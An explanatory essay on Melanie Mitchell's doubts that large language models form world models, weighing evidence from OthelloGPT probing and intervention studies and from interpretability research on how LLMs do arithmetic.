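# Melanie Mitchell's critique of claims that large language models have world models

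## The debate over understanding, and what Mitchell means by a world model

Melanie Mitchell is a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute who has studied artificial intelligence (AI) and human thought for four decades. She argues that nobody has yet produced strong evidence that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, form abstract, causal models of the world, though she does not claim that they cannot.

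### Neurons, heuristics and shortcuts

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that its makers train on huge amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The network consists of a great many neurons, and a neuron here is only a small calculation. It takes in some numbers x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products along with one more adjustable number b, and puts the sum through a fixed function f:

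a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result, a, is the neuron's activation. Neurons sit in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. Mitchell's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026), an essay for The Yale Review, uses the example of a sentence that breaks off after "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he". The LLM outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary. A training program then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. After enough of these adjustments, "deserved" gets a high probability and "apocalypse" a low one. OpenAI's GPT-3 had about 175 billion weights.

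An LLM's weights stay fixed once training ends, but its activations change with every input, so anyone who wants to know whether it keeps track of the situation in a story will look mostly at the activations. Modern chatbots have learned from more than raw text, because companies also train them further on conversations, instructions and human judgements of which answer is better.

Mitchell uses two more terms throughout her writing on the subject. A heuristic is a narrow rule that gives a right or nearly right answer in some cases without a general account of the problem. A shortcut is a statistical regularity in the data that makes such a rule work. She has more than once used the example of a network that researchers trained to sort photographs of skin lesions into benign and malignant. It did well, partly because rulers appeared more often in the photographs of malignant lesions. The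 correlation between rulers and malignancy was the shortcut, and "ruler, therefore malignant" was the heuristic. Another system had mastered the video game Breakout but played far worse when researchers moved the paddle by a few pixels. It had apparently learned patterns of pixels rather than anything like the idea of a paddle.

### The PNAS paper and its three questions

In *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (2023), Mitchell and her Santa Fe colleague David Krakauer surveyed the debate over whether LLMs understand language, and the situations it describes, in any humanlike sense. They submitted the paper to the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS) in October 2022, weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the journal published it in March 2023. Their main examples are GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA and PaLM, so the systems they call "current" are now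 several generations old.

One camp held that LLMs do understand, though not yet at a human level. It cited their fluent conversation and their results on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. PaLM often equalled or beat people on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, or whether a word keeps its meaning across two sentences. Some also argued that a word gets its meaning from its role among other concepts, so a system could learn a good deal of meaning from text alone. The opposing camp replied that predicting words teaches the form of language but not what language is about. A person knows what a tickle is from having felt one, whereas an LLM can only connect the word to other words. On this view, people who see understanding in the output have fallen for the Eliza effect, named after a very simple 1960s chatbot that convinced people it understood them.

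In a 2022 survey of 480 language researchers, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed that some generative model trained only on text could, given enough data and computing power, understand natural language "in some non-trivial sense". The wording favored agreement, since it concerned only what is possible in principle and any non-trivial understanding would count.

Mitchell and Krakauer caution against simply trusting benchmarks, using the example of BERT, an earlier and smaller language model from Google, on a test of argument comprehension. In one item, the argument is that felons should be allowed to vote, since a person who stole a car at 17 should not be barred from full citizenship for life. The system must choose whether the statement that fits this argument is that grand theft auto is a felony or that it is not. The first is correct because the argument depends on it. BERT came close to human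 performance. Then a research group noticed that certain words in the statements, such as "not", helped predict the right answer. When the group altered the data to remove those cues, BERT's performance fell to roughly that of random guessing, or about 50% correct.

That result is damning for BERT and for that version of the test, but it proves little about larger models, and extending it to them is conjecture. Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that networks on the scale of PaLM can learn so many correlations, most of them invisible to people, that any test might contain enough of them to allow a near-perfect score without humanlike understanding. Taken strictly, this would mean that neither a good score nor any other behaviour could ever count as evidence that an LLM understands. The suggestion is more useful as a reason to design tests on which the easy correlations lead to wrong answers.

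They concede that humanlike understanding has no rigorous definition. They tie it to concepts, which they define as internal mental models of things, situations, events and oneself. These models carry causal knowledge, and people use them to generalise, draw analogies, reason about what might have happened and test guesses by acting on the world. They use astronomy to illustrate how understanding grows. Ptolemy reproduced the motions of the planets with circles riding on circles, Kepler gave each planet a single ellipse, and Newton derived the ellipses from one cause, gravity. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) points out that Kepler could already predict where the planets would appear, but Newton's formulas also apply to cannonballs and tides. Someone can therefore make accurate predictions in one domain without understanding the cause.

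Mitchell and Krakauer then ask three questions. First, is it a category error to say that an LLM understands, because it associates tokens with other tokens and not with experience? Second, if it is not an error, do LLMs form something like the concept-based models that people have, and do the concepts improve as LLMs get larger? Third, if LLMs do not form such models, could their vast systems of correlations serve the same functions as human understanding, or amount to a new, nonhuman kind of understanding?

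Mitchell and Krakauer survey both camps but lean towards the sceptics about the LLMs of their day. They write that robust generalisation, counterfactual reasoning and the rest are "precisely the abilities lacking in current AI systems", though larger LLMs had shown "limited sparks" of them. They are much more open to the possibility of a nonhuman understanding. They cite AlphaZero and AlphaFold, DeepMind's systems for board games and protein structure, as cases where correlation at enormous scale may amount to a novel form of understanding, and ask whether it would then still make sense to call the correlations "spurious" or the solutions "shortcuts". This is awkward for Mitchell's own critique, because a solution is only a shortcut if there is a proper route that the machine avoided. Her best practical reply is that a method that fails when someone moves the paddle is worse than one that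 does not, whatever it is called.

She has held roughly this position as the systems have improved. In *Jagged Intelligence* she grants that AI has won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and helped to solve long-standing problems in mathematics and biology. But she concludes from its remaining odd failures that whatever world models LLMs have, if any, "are not like ours", a weaker claim than that they have none. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), a podcast interview, introduces her view that AI is an "alien intelligence" that scientists lack adequate methods to measure. On the category error, Riley (2026) reports in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human* that she is agnostic about whether intelligence requires a body. She told him that dealing with novelty takes something like a world model, or a collection of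 them, and that she does not think LLMs "yet" have that capacity.

### Four conditions, and how vague they are

Mitchell (2023) described internal models more fully in *AI's challenge of understanding the world*, her November 2023 column for the journal Science. She wrote that current AI systems "seem to be lacking" the rich internal models that people have, which reflect the causes of events and not merely the correlations among them. According to her, people use these models to predict the results of possible actions, plan in unfamiliar situations, imagine what would have happened if they had not stopped the car in time, and revise their beliefs. She added that researchers still dispute how brains implement any of this, so nobody can settle whether LLMs have such models by checking them against a known human mechanism.

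By then "world model" was becoming a slogan. In 2025 Quanta Magazine compared a world model to a computational snow globe that an AI system carries inside itself, and reported that the prominent AI researchers Yann LeCun, Demis Hassabis and Yoshua Bengio all think such models are essential for truly smart AI. They may not mean the same thing by the term. *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li calling it one of the "most overloaded terms in AI today" and LeCun calling it a buzzword. LeCun uses the term for whatever lets an AI agent predict the consequences of its own actions.

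In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the first of two essays from February 2025, Mitchell (2025) quotes three informal definitions of a world model from the research literature and identifies what they share. By these definitions, a world model exists inside the brain or the network, captures something causal about the world, is abstract or compressed, does not take the agent too much work to use, and is relevant to tasks the agent performs. She illustrates the idea with a photograph of a street scene that includes a woman on a cell phone, a man, a dog and a crosswalk. A human driver sees at once why everybody is behaving as they are and can say what would happen if an approaching car honked.

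Being *causal* is what most distinguishes a world model from a loose collection of associations, but the word is ambiguous. It can mean that a model represents causes, so that it gives the right answer about the honking car. It can also mean that a pattern of activations has effects, so that changing the pattern changes the network's output. Experimenters find it much easier to show that a pattern has effects, but a pattern that encodes a crude association would pass that test too. Mitchell is asking for a representation of causes. She leaves open how much causal structure is enough; by one definition she quotes, it is as much as the agent's tasks require.

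*Abstract* is harder to define, since she pairs it with "compressed" and sets no threshold. Newton's law fits on one line, while an LLM has hundreds of billions of weights. But an LLM is still far smaller than a list of all the sentences it can handle, so its defenders can claim that it is compressed too. The condition becomes testable if we interpret it using the Breakout case. On that reading, a system has an abstract idea of a paddle if it keeps its skill after changes that have nothing to do with being a paddle.

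The requirement that a model take little effort to use matters because almost anything would qualify without it. The written record of a chess game fixes the position of every piece, but a reader has to replay the moves to find out where the pieces stand, and nobody would call the record a model of the board. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) proposes a precise version of this requirement. It starts from a simplified copy of the process that generates the data, one that preserves the structure of that process (mathematicians call this a homomorphic image). A network state contains a world model if some intrinsically simple function, such as a linear one, maps the state to that copy. If z is the simplified state of the world and **a** is the list of activations, a linear function means that a single matrix W gives z ≈ W**a**. This definition covers less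 than Mitchell wants. It captures what she would call a map, which does not tell anyone what a honking car would cause. An experimenter may also be able to read out the simplified state easily even if the network itself makes no use of it.

The remaining condition is *relevance to the task*, and what counts as relevant depends on the task. A table of which words tend to occur together is relevant to predicting the next token and takes little computation to use, but it is nearly useless for advising a driver. This condition also avoids holding LLMs to an unfair standard, because human models are partial too. The driver's model of the dog, for example, leaves out its digestion, which the driver doesn't need to understand.

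### Andreas's ladder

All four conditions come in degrees, so a yes-or-no answer about LLMs will not tell us much. Mitchell instead uses a scale proposed by Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, which ranks models by the questions they help someone answer. She illustrates the scale with examples from the solar system.

The lowest level is a look-up table, a stock of memorised answers to a fixed set of queries. It can return Mercury as the planet closest to the Sun if that answer is stored, but it returns nothing for the second closest unless someone stored that too. A map of the planets is better because a reader can work out from it which is nearest the Sun, which is largest and much else that the mapmaker never wrote down. But the map is static. If Mercury and Earth line up at noon today, predicting their relative positions at noon tomorrow requires an orrery, a mechanical model whose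 planets move around the Sun at the proper relative speeds. Mercury covers about four degrees of its orbit in a day and Earth about one, so Mercury will be about three degrees ahead by then.

An orrery reproduces the planets' motions but contains nothing that causes them in nature. It can't show how long light takes to travel from the Sun to Earth, and because its gears have no setting for mass, it can't show how Earth's orbit would change if the Sun's mass rose by five percent. A simulator can show the effect of the extra mass because it calculates the motions from gravity. If Earth's orbit is treated as a circle and the mass is added all at once, Earth is moving slightly too slowly to stay on that circle. It falls inward onto an ellipse whose closest point to the Sun is about 91% of Earth's present distance, and the year shrinks from 365 days to about 332. The simulator can calculate this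 even though nobody has observed it. Mitchell presumes that people use this kind of model on the street scene.

She adds a complication that applies to every rung. Maps and orreries help only a user who can read them, and there is no such user inside a brain or a network. By her account, what fills that role is still poorly understood.

Mitchell groups LLMs' word embeddings with the maps. An embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a word. Training on which words occur together gives related words similar lists, and the lists for place names partly reproduce geography. She classes the ability to track who is doing what in a story as orrery-like, since it follows some dynamics without representing causal knowledge of the wider world. She knows of "not much evidence" that LLMs have detailed simulators.

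The work on stories shows how much judgement such a placement takes. In the lecture *Language Models as World Models*, Andreas (2024) describes experiments on small language models from around 2019. His team froze each model and trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a given piece of information from the activations, to determine whether a statement such as "the door is locked" was true at that point in a text. They limited the probe to a single matrix because a more powerful one might have worked out the story by itself. In text-adventure games, it recovered the complete state of an object 95% to 97% of the time. In instructions for pouring and mixing coloured liquids, the figure was about 75%, but assuming that nothing ever changes scored 63%. Accuracy for the whole scene at once was much lower. Andreas thinks these models were probably attaching to each object the latest things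 said about it and their implications. That is more than a static map but well short of simulating what liquids do.

The ladder has a weakness as a test. A good chatbot in 2026 will answer all the solar-system questions in prose, including the one about the heavier Sun, so its answers alone would place it at the top. But its training text is full of orbital mechanics, and a correct answer may come from a general model of gravity or from a close fit to worked examples. Mitchell wants to know which of these produced the answer, and questions that textbooks cover can't distinguish them.

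### Sutskever's opposing claim

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the best-known statement of the contrary view in a 2023 interview, when he said that a network trained to predict the next word accurately "is learning a world model". He argued that text is a projection of the world, and that the network learns "a compressed, abstract, usable representation" of the world, of people and of their hopes and motivations. These adjectives come close to Mitchell's conditions for a world model. Sutskever does not include "causal", but a model that predicted what people do from their hopes and motives would have to be partly causal.

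Andreas's lecture supplies an argument that makes the claim stronger than a slogan. People write about a world that is in some state, and that state changes by rules of physics and social life which are not rules of language. Write s for a possible state of the world. Then the probability of the next word is

P(next word | text) = Σₛ P(next word | s, text) × P(s | text).

One way to predict the next words is to work out which states of the world fit the text so far, predict what a writer would say next in each, and average those predictions by how likely each state is. The recipes for coloured liquids never include a step that empties an already empty beaker, so knowing which beakers are empty helps to predict the next instruction, even if the text doesn't state this. Andreas thinks this kind of inference is a good way to generate language and "maybe the only way" to do it really reliably.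 Text also contains much more than correlations, including many experiments, explanations, and accounts of what would have happened otherwise, written by people who had causal models.

But the equation does not imply that the network computes the states on the way to predicting the word. It follows from the rules of probability, so it is true of any predictor that gets the probabilities right. Training rewards lower error regardless of method, so a very large collection of heuristics that got close to the right probabilities would earn nearly the same reward. In the 2025 essay, Mitchell lists such a collection as one possibility, alongside robust world models and approximate retrieval, which is the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati's view that LLMs mostly adapt what they have memorised.

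Other critics doubt that the projection carries enough information. LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote in 2022 that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence. Tenenbaum (2026), a cognitive scientist who builds mathematical models of human thinking, holds that language models are useful for studying how people process language but that language alone is not enough to build a thinking machine. Neither statement quite describes today's chatbots, which learn from more than text. Sutskever himself said in late 2025 that these models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He can hold both views, because a representation may be sound where text is plentiful and fail elsewhere. But Mitchell would expect the same failure from a large stock of heuristics. To tell such a representation from a stock of heuristics, researchers had to examine the inside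 of a network whose world was small enough to know completely. The case they argue about most is a network trained on moves from the board game Othello.

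## The Othello experiments and why they only partly persuade her

Two players play Othello on an 8×8 board, one with black discs and one with white, starting from four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight or diagonal line between itself and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. Suppose Black opens with E3. That traps the white disc on E4 against the black one on E5, so E4 turns black. White answers with D3, which turns D4 white. The written record of this game, "E3, D3", leaves out the changes to E4 and D4, but you need to know both to work out Black's legal moves.

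The record of Othello moves stands for text, and the board stands for the world. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell describes two studies of the game as perhaps the most widely cited evidence that LLMs develop world models that nobody built into them.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) ran the earlier study, *Emergent World Representations*. They trained a small eight-layer transformer, the type of network behind LLMs, on 20 million games of random legal moves, with a token for each of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc. The network, which they called OthelloGPT, learned only to predict the next move, and its training data didn't state that there was a board or two players. On new games its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because a version trained without any games that opened with C5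 still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

### Probes and their limits

To find out whether OthelloGPT kept track of the board, Li and colleagues recorded its activations partway through many games and trained 64 probes, one for each square, to classify the square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, were wrong at least 20% of the time. The error rate fell to 1.7% with nonlinear probes, which were small neural networks with one hidden layer, on activations from the seventh layer.

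Mitchell was not impressed. She objected that if the activations held only a compressed copy of the move list, a sufficiently powerful probe could learn to decode the list and work out what was on each square. The same concern had led Andreas's team to keep their probe simple, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats it about this same experiment.

But Li and colleagues had also trained the same probes on an untrained network, whose random weights scramble the moves without erasing them. On that network, the nonlinear probes were wrong about 26% of the time, hardly better than linear ones. So probes of this size couldn't recover the board from just any record of the moves. This weakens Mitchell's objection but doesn't quite defeat it, since a trained network might store the moves in a form that is easier to decode.

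The other check was a causal intervention, in which experimenters change a network's activations and see whether its output changes as predicted. Li and colleagues picked a square and adjusted the activations **x** in small steps,

**x**′ = **x** − α ∂L/∂**x**,

where L measures how far the probe's reading is from the board they wanted and α sets the size of the step. They stopped when the probe reported a different disc on that square. In the game above, Black can now play C2, C3, C4, C5 or C6. If E4 were white, only C3 and C5 would be legal, because the other three moves rely on a black disc there. So if the network uses an internal board, changing E4 on that board should make it drop C2, C4 and C6.

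Across 1,000 such tests, the network's predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, counting both illegal moves it included and legal moves it missed, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. In another 1,000 tests, the altered board was one that no legal game could reach, and the intervention reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. This second result is the hardest to reconcile with Mitchell's objection, because the intervention can't have worked by swapping one stored game for another if no legal game leads to the altered board. Mitchell mentions Li and colleagues' interventions only in a footnote, and her first reaction seems to have given them too little weight.

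### "Mine" and "yours"

The second study, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023), addressed her objection directly. It returned to linear probes but labeled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent, rather than black or white. The probes' accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.5%.

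Simple arithmetic shows why the labels matter so much. Let m be +1 for a disc labelled "mine" and −1 for one labelled "yours", and let t be +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. A disc is black exactly when m × t = +1. If the activations encode m and t separately, a linear probe can read off either one, but no weighted sum of the two will always give the sign of their product. The network had encoded the board in the terms its task required, since the legality of a move depends on which discs belong to the player to move, not on their colour.

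Nanda and colleagues could also edit the model's representation of the board by adding a vector to its activations, **x**′ = **x** + α**p**, where **p** is the direction that their probe associates with, say, "mine" on E4. After these edits, the model's predictions contained an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without them.

A linear probe is too weak to work out a game's captures from a list of moves, so the activations must already have encoded the state of the board. Mitchell changed her mind on this point. She and some collaborators tried to disprove the result and failed. She writes that she was "quite impressed" by the paper and still is.

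Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about the thirtieth move, the network often identified the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board became readable. Late in a game most of the board is full and an empty square is more likely to be legal, so simpler cues may be enough to predict legal moves. Editing the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions at that stage, which suggests that it uses both the board and some other method.

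### A board built from small rules

None of this explains how OthelloGPT works out the state of the board. In mid-2024, students in a training programme that Nanda had created addressed this question in a blog post, "OthelloGPT Learned a Bag Of Heuristics". They used the linear probes to measure how each neuron shifted the network's encoding of each square, then worked out which moves and positions activated that neuron.

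One neuron marked B4, C4 and D4 as "yours" if A4 had just been played and B4 and C4 were occupied. If B4 and C4 held my discs and D4 held one of my opponent's, then my opponent's move at A4 captures B4 and C4. All three squares now belong to the opponent, so the rule is right. But if B4 was already the opponent's and only C4 was mine, playing A4 captures nothing along this line, because the new disc is next to another of the opponent's. C4 is still mine, but the neuron pushes it towards "yours" anyway, and other neurons have to counteract it. The rule also applies only to these squares, so the same situation one column over needs a different neuron.

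The students found many such rules, which sometimes contradicted one another but together nearly always produced the correct board. They conjectured that the network has no short, general procedure for working out which player owns each disc, though they could not rule out that it had also learned one.

Later work supports part of the conjecture. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) tried to predict each neuron's activation with a small decision tree, a chain of up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In one of the later layers, this worked well for 913 of 2,048 neurons. Replacing neurons with their trees left the network's predictions largely intact, while deleting the neurons did serious damage, so the neurons do what their rules describe. But the network also has other ways to reach the same answer. Deleting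 only the neurons for one pattern of discs usually didn't eliminate the move that the pattern made legal from the network's predictions. Outside the central squares, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.8% when a different pattern made the move legal.

"Bag of heuristics" does not describe all of this well. A move in Othello is legal if any one of a limited set of patterns is present, about 15 to 18 for each square, so a neuron that reliably detects one of these patterns is carrying out part of the actual rule. An ordinary program for finding legal moves would also run through a long series of local checks, and it would still count as an algorithm. OthelloGPT has to do much of this checking in parallel because its eight layers are too few to replay a 50-move game one move at a time. The A4 neuron is a better example of a heuristic, since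 its rule is sometimes false. The case for a bag of heuristics is therefore stronger for how the network builds the board than for how it chooses moves from it.

### The four conditions

Opinions of the Othello work still differ widely. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats OthelloGPT as a "compelling affirmative example" of an internal model. Mitchell grants that its representation of the board is causal and relevant to the task, but thinks nobody has shown that it is abstract or efficient to use. She compares it to Ptolemy's epicycles rather than to an orrery.

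*Relevance* is easy to grant, because the legal moves depend on the board. Mitchell is more generous on *causality* than her definition requires, since editing the network's internal board shows only that this board affects its predictions. There is some evidence that the network also represents causes. Nanda and colleagues found that it marks which discs the latest move flipped, and that editing those marks changes its predictions. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, trained probes that distinguish legal moves from three kinds of illegal ones: playing on an occupied square, capturing nothing, and playing out of turn. They did not test whether the network uses this information. They also found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves rises during the game, reaching 7.1% by move 58.

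The evidence that the board is represented *abstractly* is stronger than Mitchell's essay suggests, at least for the version of OthelloGPT trained on random games. Different openings can lead to the same position, and a player with an abstract idea of the board would then treat them alike. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested OthelloGPT on this, and it scored 0.98 out of 1. When they replaced a tenth of its chosen moves with random legal ones, it still finished 97% of its games without an illegal move, which a network that had only memorised sequences would not do.

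On the same tests, a version that Li and colleagues had trained on games between human players scored 0.00 on recognising equal positions, and only 5% of its games stayed legal after the random moves. This matters for LLMs because their training text also comes from people pursuing goals, not from random sampling. But a shortage of data probably explains some of the failure, since there were only about 140,000 human games, against 20 million random ones. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) found that networks trained on 200,000 random games predicted illegal moves at least 13% of the time.

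Yuan and Søgaard trained seven types of language model on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. With the full set of random games, all seven had error rates below 0.1% when predicting one move, but between about 3% and 6% when producing two. Two ordinary predictions in a row should fail only about 0.2% of the time, so producing two moves probably requires something more. Prior training on language often made the results worse. Yuan and Søgaard distrusted probes, so they looked for a linear map that would align one model's activations with another's. They reported up to 99% accuracy, even without matched examples, and consider this much stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier studies. It does show that the original result was not limited to one network. But similar networks trained on the same games might also learn similar heuristics, which could align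 just as well.

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, bring more direct evidence of abstraction. The older linear probes treat the board as 192 separate facts, three possible states for each of 64 squares. Lee and colleagues showed that these can be rebuilt from one list of numbers **r** for each square and another list **f** for each state, with a matrix B that records which goes with which in the current position. The score for state c on square s is

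score(s, c) = **r**ₛᵀ B **f**꜀.

Their probe still reached 99% accuracy, and the lists for the squares reflected the rows and columns of the board. But the saving in size was modest. They needed 52 numbers to describe each of the 64 squares, so the result is more a sign of shared structure than of a compact theory of the game. The result also concerns how the network stores the board, which could be orderly even if the network uses a jumble of rules to work out what is on each square.

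How easy the network's internal representation of the board is to use depends on the purpose. A single matrix is enough to read it, and the network's later layers use it to find legal moves. Mitchell wants a model that would also help with new questions and new situations, such as a larger board.

### Would a 10×10 board be a fair test?

Mitchell writes that OthelloGPT's rules are specific to its version of the game and "can't be easily adapted" to, for instance, a 10×10 board. That is true, but it would be true whatever the network had learned. A 10×10 board has 96 squares to play on, not counting the four filled at the start, and OthelloGPT has tokens for only 60, so it can't receive or produce a move on the other 36. Even a network with a perfect general understanding of captures would fail. The students' finding that rules don't carry over from one part of the board to another supports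 her point better.

A fairer test would keep the 8×8 board and change a rule. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) did something close to this in *MetaOthello*, in which they thank Mitchell for her comments. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost discs in a trapped line, and in another, trapped discs disappear. They trained networks on pairs of games and found that each network used largely the same internal board for both. Probe directions learned from ordinary Othello worked almost as well for editing the board in the other game. For the first variant, a small circuit in the middle layers determined which rules applied when a sequence of moves was legal in both games.

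This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the rules are so specific that nothing carries over. But the networks saw 20 million examples of each game from the start, so they never had to adapt to a rule they hadn't seen. Chawla and colleagues also use "world model" in a weaker sense than Mitchell does, to mean any internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state, and OthelloGPT plainly has a world model in that sense.

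Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, did test adaptation, though to new questions rather than new rules. They further trained networks that had learned Othello on small sets of games in which every board had a random label, 0 or 1. A network that relied on the board should give the same label to any two games that reach the same position. The transformer scored 0.70 out of 1 on this test, no better than the 0.71 of a network with no Othello training. The transformer was also worse than the untrained network at telling different boards apart, and tended to give the same label to boards that allow the same legal moves.

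Random labels are an odd thing to ask about a board, but a person with the position in mind could easily give the same answer to the same position twice. The result therefore supports Mitchell's doubts about adaptation. Linear probes show that the network contains information about the board, but further training makes little use of it. Neither study tries the simplest version of the test, which would be to train the finished OthelloGPT on games with one changed rule and count how many games it needs to learn the new rule, compared with an untrained network.

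## Arithmetic and route-finding by many narrow rules

OthelloGPT is a small network that has only ever processed one board game, so finding a bag of heuristics inside it doesn't prove that LLMs contain one. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell addresses this gap in a single sentence, citing other papers to say that transformers probably rely on many narrow rules when they do arithmetic (imperfectly), plan routes, or carry out other tasks. She then suggests that today's LLMs may still be brittle because they rely on much larger collections of such rules. The main arithmetic study examined LLMs and found narrow rules in them, but the best-known route-planning study trained networks only on taxi routes and did not look for rules inside them.

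### How Llama subtracts 68 from 226

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four LLMs: Meta's Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, and the older, weaker Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They gave each model short problems such as "226 − 68 =", using numbers from 0 to 300. Each number was a single token, and the models had to answer without writing out any working.

To find the parts of a model that do arithmetic, researchers ran it on "226 − 68 =" but replaced one component's activations with those it had produced for an unrelated problem, such as "21 + 17 =". If this made 158 less likely or 38 more likely, the component mattered. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads, which copy information from one token to another, moved the two numbers and the operator to the position of the equals sign. Addition, subtraction and division needed six heads each, and multiplication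 needed 20. Neurons in the second half of the network did most of the remaining computation.

Nikankin and colleagues called these parts the circuit. To check that they had found nearly all of it, they replaced everything outside it with average activations and calculated

F = (S_circuit − S_none) / (S_full − S_none).

Here S is the network's score for the correct answer divided by its highest score for any answer. S_full comes from the intact network, and S_none from a network in which every component is replaced by its average. F averaged 0.96 over the four operations. The statement that the circuit accounts for 96% of the model's performance refers to this average, not to the share of problems the circuit alone got right. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers, or 3,200 in total for each operation, were enough to keep F high.

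These neurons all contribute to the answer in the same way. The score they add to a candidate answer r is roughly

score(r) = a₁v₁(r) + a₂v₂(r) + … + aₙvₙ(r),

where a is a neuron's activation and v(r) is a fixed number for how strongly that neuron favours r. One neuron becomes active on subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. On its own it leaves 31 candidates. Other neurons respond to remainders or to particular digits. Suppose that some favour even answers, some favour answers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, and some favour a 5 in the tens place. Only 158, 168 and 178 are in the range and pass the tests for evenness and remainder, and only 158 has the 5. None of these rules subtracts 68 from 226, but 158 gets a small vote from every one of them.

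Nikankin and colleagues defined the types of rule by hand, after looking at what activated the neurons. The types were ranges, remainders, digit patterns, pairs of equal numbers and, for division only, small sets of unrelated answers. A neuron counted as following a rule if the problems it responded to most strongly included at least 60% of those the rule covers. By this standard, 91% of the top neurons matched a rule. A 60% overlap is not a strict test, so the knock-out experiments are stronger evidence.

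When the researchers switched off all the neurons that followed one rule, accuracy on the problems it covers fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%. Accuracy on other problems fell less. For each problem, they also switched off neurons drawn from all the rules that applied to it, which reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons with other rules. In Pythia, switching off 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. The model therefore relies on these rules, but it can still answer correctly without one of them because several others support the same answer.

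Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more neurons applied to the problems it got wrong, so a shortage of rules did not cause the errors. The neurons' combined support for the correct answer was slightly weaker on those problems, whereas an exact algorithm would have no such weak spots.

They also followed Pythia through training, from step 23,000 to step 143,000. The final rules appeared gradually, and at each checkpoint the neurons that remained at the end already accounted for about 79% of the rules' effect. They saw no sign of an earlier, different method. But Pythia is a poor model for studying this, since after training it got only 30% of these additions and 4% of the subtractions right. It got 75% of the divisions right, but half of those problems have the answer 0 because the task ignores fractions.

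All four models are well behind those of 2026, and answering short sums in one step is an unusual test for a language model. A current chatbot can write out its working or run a program. If it writes out a column subtraction, it can carry out a general procedure using only a narrow rule at each step. Nikankin and colleagues also point out that column methods depend on separating the digits, which is harder for a model that receives "226" as one token. The search could also find only the types of rule that people had thought to look for.

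### Dials, digits and rough estimates

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and a slightly newer Llama, and concluded that they do use an algorithm. They found that these models encode a number a as a position on a line together with positions on several circles:

helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …] for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100,

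where C is a matrix fitted to the activations. The circles work like clock dials. On the dial with ten positions, 36 and 46 point the same way because both end in 6. To add 36 and 59, start at 216°, the position for 6, and turn by another 324° for the 9. The total is 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, the position for 5. On the dial with 100 positions, the same procedure ends at 342°, which is the position for 95.

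*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* describes a small network that adds numbers and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. If the network added on a single circle, like a dial, the numbers next to the right answer would score almost as well as the answer itself. It avoids this problem by adding on several circles at once.

Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the activations for a number with their fitted helix and found that this preserved most of what GPT-J needs for addition. They also identified which layers build the helix for the sum and which read the answer from it. But they couldn't isolate the step that combines the two helices, and they acknowledge that the clock method may be one of several. The helix for the sum mattered less in Llama than in the other two models, and the helix for a single number accounted less well for division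 and multiplication.

I think the two accounts are less opposed than their titles suggest.

A neuron that uses the ten-position dial will respond to every sum ending in 5, and Nikankin and colleagues would list it as a digit-pattern rule. A neuron that activates when the answer is between 150 and 180 must already have combined both numbers, which amounts to a rough subtraction. The same neurons could look like a bag of heuristics when catalogued one by one, and like an algorithm once someone finds the code they all take as input. Nikankin and colleagues would not go that far. They had argued that the periodic patterns found in earlier work were only part of a more complex mechanism.

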